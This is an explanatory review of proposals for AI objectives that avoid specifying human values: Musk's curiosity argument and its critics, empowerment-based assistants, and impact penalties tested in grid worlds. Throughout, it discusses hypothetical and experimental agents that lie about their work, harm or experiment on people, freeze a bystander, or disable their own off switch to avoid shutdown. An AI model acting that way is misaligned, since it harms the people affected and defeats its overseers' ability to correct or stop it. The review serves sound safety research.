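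When Patel raised this problem, Musk answered that reality is the best verifier because an AI cannot fool physics, and a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel objected that an AI could design a rocket that works and still lie to people about what it had done, and Musk conceded that people do get fooled. He proposed better tools for tracing an AI's mistakes to their origin in the model. These tools may well help, but they would help just as much if the AI had any other goal. Musk also said "I'm not saying the AI will necessarily adhere to its mission", so even he presents the first premise as a hope.

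Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and, if it started dissecting people, order it to stop, whereas an AI that was curious above all else would have no reason to obey. He also doubts that training an AI to be good makes it likely to turn evil. As far as he could tell, for example, training ChatGPT against Nazism had just made it anti-Nazi. If the danger were real, an AI trained to be curious might also turn into its opposite and prefer moon dust to cities.

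### Interesting compared with what?

Few people would disagree that humanity is more interesting than bare rock, but Patel asked why an AI that could rearrange matter on a large scale would find people more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He argued that if the AI eliminated humanity, it would gain the resources for a tiny number of extra robots, all much like the ones it already had, and lose the information associated with humanity.

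Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why the robots would have to be alike, since an AI that valued variety could build different ones. He points out that, for an agent that maximises something, people have to be better than every other use of the same resources, not just better than a trivial alternative.

Mowshowitz also separates interest from understanding, arguing that an AI that wants to understand the universe might prefer a simpler one. The question of where humanity will go, for example, is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". This objection works if "understand" means predicting correctly, because an agent rewarded for correct predictions has a reason to simplify its world, like the ideal prediction-seeker that feeds itself perfectly predictable observations. It doesn't work if "understand" means learning, because an agent rewarded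 for learning would soon have nothing left to learn in a simple world.

A learner's interest fades, which is a greater problem for the claim that a curious machine would protect people. Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally kept colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, and went back to less pleasant experiments once they had found out.

Suppose the resident of the flat chooses among eight breakfasts with fixed probabilities, and the robot starts out considering every set of probabilities equally plausible. Her first breakfast gives the robot about 0.52 bits of information, the same as her first search for her glasses. After a year of breakfasts, the next one gives about 0.013 bits. If the robot has never seen a plate fall and gives even odds that it will break, dropping one still gives 1 bit, as much as 74 such breakfasts.

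A superintelligence would take longer to lose interest in people than in simpler subjects, but it might also find more efficient ways to study them. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps as crude as the citizens of the computer game *SimCity*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cares about truth above all would find happy, healthy, free people an inefficient way to produce truths. The same reasoning applies to an AI that seeks knowledge.

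Musk's point about the tiny number of extra robots is a partial answer. If people use only a very small share of the AI's resources, and the AI has already learned most of what it can from its other projects, it might gain very little by getting rid of people. However, an agent that maximises information would still pursue even a small gain. The point also supports keeping some people but not everyone, because the AI may learn nearly as much from a few million people as from several billion.

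### From interest to preservation

Even if people remained the most interesting thing an AI could study, it might still harm them. Alexander replies that many researchers find fruit flies fascinating, but this seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them. It might also be curious about the wrong part of us. If the way fingerprints form turned out to be the most complex thing about people, it could grow a trillion fingers in vats. Shin mentions the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

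These examples are deliberately lurid, but a simple calculation supports them. After a year of ordinary breakfasts, the robot learns 0.013 bits from one more. On the first morning without heating, the resident's choices may follow new probabilities that the robot knows nothing about, so it would learn about 0.52 bits, or 39 times as much. It would learn just as much from the first morning after a surprise party. An information-gain reward ranks ways of treating her by how little the robot knows about their results, regardless of whether she enjoys them.

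A robot that becomes interested in a resident it used to ignore as noise can therefore still neglect her, but in a different way. It now treats her as a source of data, so its reward depends on her behaviour but still not on her interests.

In his interview with Musk, Patel observed that people try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees through it. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected zones instead. This is true, but many people want to protect chimpanzees for the animals' own sake, and people have also put chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity alone.

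Musk returned to the comparison in a conversation with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, published in October 2026. In the Chinese version in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he expects a curious AI to support humanity in order to see what it becomes. A few answers later, he adds that an AI thousands or millions of times more intelligent than us would probably not care about us at all, and would leave us alone as we leave chimpanzees alone in the jungle. He may have meant only that it would not bother to rule us, which is compatible with curiosity. If he meant that it would take no interest in us, his second premise fails.

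A curious AI that preserved people could still alter them. Mowshowitz asks whether people would have a good time if an AI optimised humanity to be as interesting as possible to the AI. Novelists who want a character to be interesting rarely give them an easy life, and an AI could likewise make real people's lives harder without killing anyone.

### What curiosity could protect

The best defence of Musk's argument leaves out the comparison with rocks and rests on what a patient learner would lose if people were gone. Unlike a coin with a fixed bias, people change their minds, learn from one another and invent things, so there may always be more to find out about them.

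If the resident's tastes changed so often that only the last 30 breakfasts helped predict the next, the robot's information gain would settle at about 0.13 bits a day instead of shrinking towards zero. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, that adds up to about 130 bits. The robot would lose this information if it drove her out of the flat for good, so it would do that only for an experiment that taught it more than 130 bits.

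A curious robot has a reason to preserve a source of information, because destroying it would forfeit everything the robot could still learn from it. This gives the woman in the flat real protection, and more than the vase has, since the robot learns the most important thing about the vase by breaking it. But the protection fails if the robot expects to learn more by losing her than by keeping her, and it covers only her presence in the flat. The robot could even increase its information gain by unsettling her life so that her old habits no longer predicted her new ones.

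A defender can also answer the objection about tanks by arguing that captive people would soon repeat themselves, while free people would keep doing new things. A wise observer might therefore leave people alone, as field biologists try not to disturb the animals they watch. If this is right, curiosity could protect people's freedom as well as their existence, which is probably the most the argument can establish. But biologists who take care not to disturb a troop of monkeys may also leave its wounded untreated. A machine that observed people this way would leave the resident stuck behind the jammed bathroom door, even though it would not experiment on them.

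Schmidhuber has argued that curious machines would take an interest in life. This is plausible because living things are full of patterns that an observer can gradually learn. But his 1991 system rewarded changes in how reliable its predictions were, which suggests a limit to this interest. An AI with that reward would be interested in life only while the reliability of its predictions about life was still changing, and it could improve those predictions either by watching an epidemic or by curing one.

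By December 2026 Musk was offering another reason to keep people that does not depend on curiosity. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), says he called people civilisation's most reliable safety net, because they have proved themselves on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. An AI that doubted its own reliability might therefore keep some people as a backup. This reason would weaken as the AI proved reliable, and it would require only that people could still serve as a backup, not that they were happy. In the same interview, Musk said there was a non-zero chance that a runaway superintelligence would kill all or nearly all of humanity.

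Musk also defends the plan as better than nothing. If nobody can stop or control superintelligence, even an unreliable reason for it to keep people around would improve their chances. This is reasonable if there are no alternatives, but Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that people can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

In these defences, the AI values people's continued behaviour, freedom from disturbance and usefulness as a backup for its own purposes, but none of the defences includes people's welfare. Adding truth and beauty to curiosity does not obviously change this, since an AI could hold accurate beliefs about a suffering person and find her portrait beautiful without valuing her welfare.

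Musk told Patel that he would also remind Grok, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." If training could make Grok reliably follow such an instruction, its objective would include people whether or not it found them interesting. But somebody would then have to decide what counts as good for people, which Musk hoped to avoid by relying on curiosity.

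## Rewarding an agent for the options people have

Another way to avoid deciding what is good for people is to reward an agent for how much people are able to do, and let them choose what to do. A household robot with this reward would only have to keep both breakfast and a bath available to the resident, without knowing which one the resident wants.

The usual measure of people's options is empowerment, calculated for the person instead of the robot, so the robot gets more reward for clearing boxes out of the resident's way. Unlike the curiosity rewards, this reward depends on what happens to her.

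### Clearing the way without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the agent has:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers general duties such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

They first tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and only the helper could move them. The alternative was goal inference, in which the helper watches the person's moves and estimates which of several candidate goals they are heading for. With the person in the middle of the grid and a block on each side, 100 trials gave these results (the average number of steps leaves out failed trials):

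| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, so the trial stalled. The empowerment helper avoided this failure but took longer because it cleared space in general rather than a path to the goal.

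Du and colleagues also tested 20 real people on *Lunar Lander*, a difficult video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so the copilot simulated ten random continuations from each state and received a bonus for the variance of the final positions. This is a rough substitute, because random gusts of wind would raise the variance while reducing the player's control. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They reported having more control, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of survey questions.

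When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered. Hovering fits the reward because a craft in the air can still go to many places, and landing ends those options.

### Counting choices by watching

To calculate someone's empowerment, an agent needs to know what actions they have and what each would do. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. They justify rewarding it for the choices available to another agent by citing Turner and colleagues' theorems that having more options is useful for most goals. These theorems are usually cited as a reason to worry about what agents will do for themselves, but the paper uses them as a reason to expect that an agent can help somebody whose goal it does not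 know.

They propose three measures of the other agent's choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the other agent can reach in n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of where it will be after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action.

All three are easier to estimate than empowerment, but they can differ from it. Suppose a faulty lift takes the resident to one of eight floors at random, whichever button she presses. Her entropic choice is 3 bits and her empowerment is 0. A helper that maximised entropic choice would have no reason to repair the lift, which is the noisy-TV problem again. Immediate choice is 2 bits if the resident is equally likely to walk in any of four directions, but 0 if she has decided to go to the kitchen. A helper that maximised it would therefore get more reward when she is undecided.

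These weaknesses did not show up in the main experiments. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. A helper rewarded for the other agent's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded directly for the apples. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for a fleeing agent's choice protected it from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the fleeing agent's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, whereas the fleeing agent's reward came only when it was caught.

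Two simpler tests on a grid were less encouraging. In the first, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open. In the second, it only had to stay out of the way while the other agent walked into a dead end to fetch an apple. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future passed both tests. But when the helper looked only a short way ahead and still weighed future choice heavily, it stood in the entrance and kept the other agent out, because a dead end offers few choices. Du and colleagues' method failed at least one test at each of the three horizons Franzmeyer and colleagues tried. With a three-step horizon, it opened the door but blocked the dead end.

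The resident's bedroom is also a dead end, so a robot that looked only a few steps ahead might keep her out of bed to preserve her options.

### When more empowerment means more reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* applies its measure of effective empowerment to the person being helped. At each step, the helper's reward estimates how much the person's action a reveals about a later state s⁺:

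$$\log_2\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

Suppose the resident ends up in the kitchen one time in four, and always when she turns left in the hall. If she turns left and reaches the kitchen, the reward is log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.25), or 2 bits. If boxes force her into the kitchen whichever way she turns, the reward is 0. The helper estimates the ratio in the logarithm from three representations: one of the situation including her action, one of the situation without it, and one of the later state. It learns all three from experience, so it needs no simulator.

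The paper also proves that empowering people can help them get what they want. Let E be the person's effective empowerment over time and J the reward they obtain, averaged over the goals they might have. Then, if the helper looks far enough ahead,

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{E}$$

where e is about 2.718 and β here measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. Quadrupling E doubles the reward that the theorem guarantees.

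The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the ways of valuing the states of the world. The guarantee therefore holds on average across hypothetical people, most of whom would care as much about the position of a chair as about their health. The second assumption is that every state remains reachable, which is false in a flat with a breakable vase.

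In *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen, this helper worked with a program trained to imitate human players, not with real people. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91 on average, compared with 69 when the helper moved at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. Both methods have the same aim, so the gap between their scores shows how much depends on the way empowerment is estimated.

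### Language models that stop at the next decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong guess. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only the predictable part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

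The method cuts existing programs off at random points. A language model then estimates the probability of each following token, which is a word or piece of a word. The assistant trains on the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold of 2<sup>−η</sup>, which is 0.80 when η is 0.32. If the next three tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and the fourth has a probability of 0.3, the combined probability is 0.86 after three tokens and 0.26 after four, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

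This relates to empowerment because a person's next token cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy. Predictable text therefore gives the person little influence, and they lose little when a program writes it for them. But an unpredictable token does not necessarily give them much influence. It may be an important decision or just an arbitrary variable name, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

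In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an ordinary one limited to 20-token suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. Ellis and colleagues used only short competitive programming problems, and the "human" programs in the training data came from another language model, but the study is still good evidence that people like an assistant that ends its suggestions at a suitable point.

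Empower's results are not evidence that the assistant leaves people more capable in the long run. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. A programmer who always accepts the predictable lines might eventually forget how to write them, and Empower would not account for this because it measures only the influence of the next token.

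### The person the assistant does not serve

In the experiments so far, the assistant had only one person to help. A home often contains somebody else, such as a lodger, whose options are not part of the reward. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grids for measuring what happens to such a bystander. Each grid is 5 by 5 squares and contains walls and boxes. A user and a bystander walk towards their own goals, and new goals appear when they arrive. The assistant helps only the user.

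Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as a loss of effective empowerment compared with what the bystander would have had beside a reference assistant:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference}) - J_B(\text{trained})$$

J<sub>B</sub> adds up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, looking three steps ahead at each point. The reference assistant acts at random. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability and trained assistants with two different objectives. The share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence was:

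| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The caption of the original table refers to the assistant disempowering "the user", but the definition and the rest of the text show that the figures are for the bystander. The researchers gave the "goal inference" assistant the user's goal, so its job was easier than its name implies.

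The difference between the objectives was significant only for the two assistants that could move boxes from anywhere. The other figures are hard to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so if the researchers applied no further threshold, an assistant that was no better or worse for the bystander than random movement could score around 50%. Random movement is also an odd baseline, because a random assistant may open a blocked path by accident. A comparison with an assistant that did nothing would show more clearly whether the bystander would be better off without the assistant. The layouts are not typical of homes either, because the generator boxes the user in at the start to give the assistant something to do.

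These doubts cannot explain a figure as high as 96%. That assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, and in the layout the researchers examined closely, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. They suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. This hypothesis fits the behaviour, and noise-resistant curious agents would treat a resident similarly.

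The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment could also freeze the bystander, but it disempowered the bystander in only 27% of layouts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the assistant calculating the user's options by simulating a bystander who moved at random, so that it already allowed for the bystander's movements and gained little by stopping them. If so, the low figure may depend on a shortcut in the calculation, because an assistant that correctly predicted the effect of freezing would calculate that a motionless bystander is less likely to get in the user's way.

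Assistants could also harm the bystander without freezing anyone. One assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but learned to leave it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This closely resembles the case of the woman behind the jammed bathroom door. The bystander's loss was smaller when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, since the corner was somewhere the user might go.

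Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such losses occur. They call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant chooses trade-offs, with later steps counting for less, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the assistants. The bystander loses overall if

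$$\eta\,\delta > \varepsilon$$

If the assistant blocks the lodger's way 10 more times, and the lodger loses at least 0.2 bits each time, the total loss is at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently gains the lodger at most 1.5 bits, the lodger still loses at least 0.5 bits overall. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and an engineer would have to measure the bystander's empowerment to know ε. But it does show that the effect on the bystander depends on how often the assistant chooses trade-offs, not how many the layout offers, which is why two objectives can have such different effects in the same grid.

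The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. Weighting both people equally was an arbitrary choice, and someone who buys a robot may not want it to weigh a lodger's convenience equally with their own.

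### A fair measure of people's power

A plain sum counts 1 bit the same whether it goes to somebody who has 10 or somebody who has none. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design a measure for a whole population that distinguishes these cases. They list conditions the measure should satisfy and work out which formulas satisfy them.

The first step is a person's capability C to reach a goal, which is roughly the probability that they will reach it, with later success counting for less. The calculation uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and their expectations of one another. A person's power, in bits, then combines the capabilities for all the goals they might have:

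$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

Someone who can reach any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives extra weight to reliability, so four goals that a person would reach half the time each count as much as one certain goal. Heitzig and Potham's conditions require an exponent above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice.

For the population, they require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, and that no gain to one person should make up for certain losses to another. These and other conditions lead to

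$$P = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where the sum covers all people h, and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. Take two people with 1 bit each and a ξ of 1. P is then 0. If one of them loses their last bit, P falls below 0 however much the other gains.

This protection weakens as the population grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others, who also start with 1 bit each, cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if k is at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1. With ξ at 2, this holds for up to three others, but four could outweigh the loss if each rose from 1 bit to just over 2. Protecting one person against the gains of a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

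Another formula combines P over time and over uncertain futures, again giving extra weight to the worst cases. The robot favours actions that raise the result but does not always choose the highest-scoring one, because the measure will probably miss something important about power, and extreme optimisation could exploit that omission.

Heitzig and Potham tested none of this in experiments, but they calculated what such a robot would do in some simple situations:

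- **It would limit menus.** Suppose the resident is ten times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any other particular dish. Her power is greatest with nine dishes, at about 1.5 bits. With 50 dishes it falls to 0.5 bits, because she makes more mistakes.
- **It would ask for confirmation.** If she gives the wrong order 10% of the time and a step of delay costs 1%, her capability is 0.89 when the robot obeys immediately and 0.96 when it asks once. Asking twice is slightly worse.
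- **It would usually accept being paused but not being destroyed.** In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot leaves the pause button working if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven, but it disables the button that would destroy it.

A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would not behave in either of the first two ways, because that measure is calculated as if people made perfect use of their options. The third prediction is much less welcome, because the person cannot get rid of the robot, even though it resists destruction for her sake rather than its own. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate ones would make their goals harder to reach.

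### Where options and welfare come apart

All these measures count the options people have rather than how well their lives go. Losing options often does make a person's life worse, as when someone is trapped behind a box, which is bad for almost anybody. The difference between having options and living well matters most when a person cares about some options much more than others.

Suppose the resident can reliably do eight things but cares about only one of them, phoning her sister. If the robot takes away the phone and brings her two jigsaw puzzles, she can do nine things, and her power rises from 3 bits to 3.17. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could learn which goals people actually have and weight them accordingly. This would solve the problem, but the robot would again have to guess what she wants, which the approach was meant to avoid.

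People also give up options on purpose, as when they sign a lease or go to sleep. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. People don't want an assistant to hinder such decisions because they reduce their options. The copilot that would not let players land made this mistake on a small scale.

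Once the child can walk, rewarding options raises the opposite problem. If a toddler can open eight cupboards and one contains bleach, locking that cupboard reduces the toddler's options from 3 bits to 2.81. A robot that looked three steps ahead, as in Disempower-Grid, would leave it unlocked. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure does better, because a poisoned child loses many later options. It would protect the child less well from painful injuries that don't disable, since pain reduces the measure only if it stops somebody from reaching their goals.

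Nobody in these experiments wanted to be left alone, so we have to infer that case from the formulas. A robot that preserves the resident's options should let her shut her bedroom door, because shutting it is one of the things she can do. But if she wants the robot to leave permanently, that is only one of many goals she could have, and most of the others would be harder to reach without its help. The robot therefore has a reason to stay, which gets stronger the more useful it is.

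Finally, one person's options may include control over somebody else. Suppose the resident and her lodger can each choose among eight activities, which gives them 3 bits each. If the robot lets the resident dictate what the lodger does, she can choose among 64 combinations, or 6 bits, and the lodger has 0. The sum is 6 bits either way, so a robot that maximises the sum has no preference between leaving both people free and putting the lodger under the resident's control. A robot that maximises only the resident's options prefers to give her control.

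Heitzig and Potham's formula for the population clearly penalizes it. With the same numbers of bits and a ξ of 1, P falls from 2 to just below 0. Their measure is the only one here that treats domination as a loss, although they leave the study of how one person's choices affect another's power to future research. Somebody also has to decide who is included in the sum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that a developer could easily make an assistant empower one chosen person, or reverse the sign of the reward so that the assistant handicaps political opponents.

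## Penalising an agent's impact

To reward people's options, designers have to model what people can do and decide whose options count. They can avoid both by penalising the robot for changing its surroundings, whoever those surroundings belong to. At each step, the robot then receives its task reward minus an impact penalty:

$$r-\lambda\,d(s_t;s'_t)$$

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state the robot has brought about, and s′<sub>t</sub> is the baseline, a state that stands for how things would otherwise have been. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that a poor baseline and a poor deviation measure create different bad incentives, so designers should choose each with care.

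They prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions because some tasks need such actions. For example, a robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, whereas the delivery robot gains very little by pushing past the vase to save two steps.

### Measuring what the agent can no longer reach

A simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. The reachability of state y from state x is

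$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N<sub>π</sub>(x; y) is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. When the discount factor γ<sub>r</sub> is 1, this is just the probability of ever getting there. A penalty of 1 − R(s<sub>t</sub>; s′<sub>t</sub>) is then 0 for anything the robot can undo and 1 for anything it can't. But a robot that has broken one egg already pays the maximum, so it could go on to break a hundred vases at no further cost.

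Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states s:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

In the flat with 100 places and one vase, the robot can reach all 200 states while the vase is whole and only 100 once it is broken, so d is 0.5 if γ<sub>r</sub> is 1. The delivery robot gained about 0.02 by pushing past the vase, so it goes through the kitchen instead if λ is above about 0.04.

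The measure is less sensitive to the amount of damage than this example suggests. If the flat holds a hundred vases, breaking one makes half of all states unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all of them raises the penalty to almost 1, so the other ninety-nine vases together add no more to the penalty than the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. This could correct the problem, but people would again have to judge what matters.

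### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often correct a reward after watching a robot misbehave. The correction comes too late if the robot has already destroyed something that the right reward depends on. Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, therefore penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards R<sub>i</sub>:

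$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the discounted return the agent would get from R<sub>i</sub> if it took action a and then pursued R<sub>i</sub> as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, one for putting flowers in the vase and one for cleaning the windows, and the robot could get a return of 10 from either. Breaking the vase reduces the first return to 0 and doesn't change the second, so the penalty is λ times 10/20, or 0.5λ.

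The auxiliary rewards need not involve vases. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and as few as five such rewards were enough to prevent side effects. But random goals may protect a vase in a flat only weakly. If travel time doesn't matter, pursuing one means going to the best state within reach and staying there. With 200 states in reach, the best random number averages 0.995, and with the 100 left after the vase breaks, it averages 0.990. Breaking the vase therefore lowers what the robot could attain by about half a per cent. With λ at 0.67, their default, the penalty would be about 0.003, which is less than the 0.02 the robot gains by breaking the vase. For more complicated settings, Turner and colleagues suggest using goals from the agent's own line of work, such as handling vases and cleaning.

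AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. Avoiding a shutdown increases what the agent can do, so it counts as a gain.

### How baselines go wrong

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid-world sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a belt towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent penalised for changes from the starting state has a reason to take the dish away. Agents using this baseline with either relative reachability or AUP did so. A household robot with the same kind of penalty might take away a resident's food to stop them eating it.

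The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. In that state the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

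The stepwise inaction baseline compares each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its last step only. The agent pays for each change once, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo a rescue later. To catch delayed damage, the stepwise version of relative reachability also looks at what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. It replaces R(x; s) in the formula above with

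$$\bar R(x;s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R(x_k;s)$$

where x<sub>k</sub> is the state k steps after x if the agent stays idle. Suppose the robot leaves the vase rocking on the edge of a shelf, where it could still catch it for two steps before it breaks. With a γ of 0.99, d is 0.49, almost as much as for smashing it directly.

This baseline also has problems. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase will break if it then does nothing. One step later, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

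Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, and Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn in *SafeLife 1.0* that the agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice. For the same reason, a home robot that steadies the resident on the stairs could let go of her without penalty. No baseline avoids all these problems, but the stepwise one is still used, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

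### Tests in small grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five levels with up to a few dozen states each. The agent could wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person who paced up and down, disable its own off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which agents avoided each of these:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
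|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, looking nine steps ahead | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

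Looking one step ahead was not enough to protect the off switch, because an agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch on the next. The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which used an older baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five levels with their choice of baseline and penalty.

Each level tested for a failure that the researchers already had in mind, so passing all five is a minimum requirement. Krakovna and colleagues describe their own tests in much the same way.

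### AUP in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife is a harder test with billions of states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid comes to life or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on its reward, and a single move can set off changes that spread across the board. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

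Wainwright and Eckersley first penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. On some boards, certain cells kept producing new yellow patterns at random, and the penalty led the agent to destroy those patterns to restore the original board. This is the same kind of interference as taking away the sushi.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave AUP a single auxiliary reward. The agent first made 100,000 random moves. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the board into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen what it should mean. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise it and 3.9 million learning the real task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. These are the results relative to the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty:

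| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Create patterns, random yellow cells | 39% | 111% |

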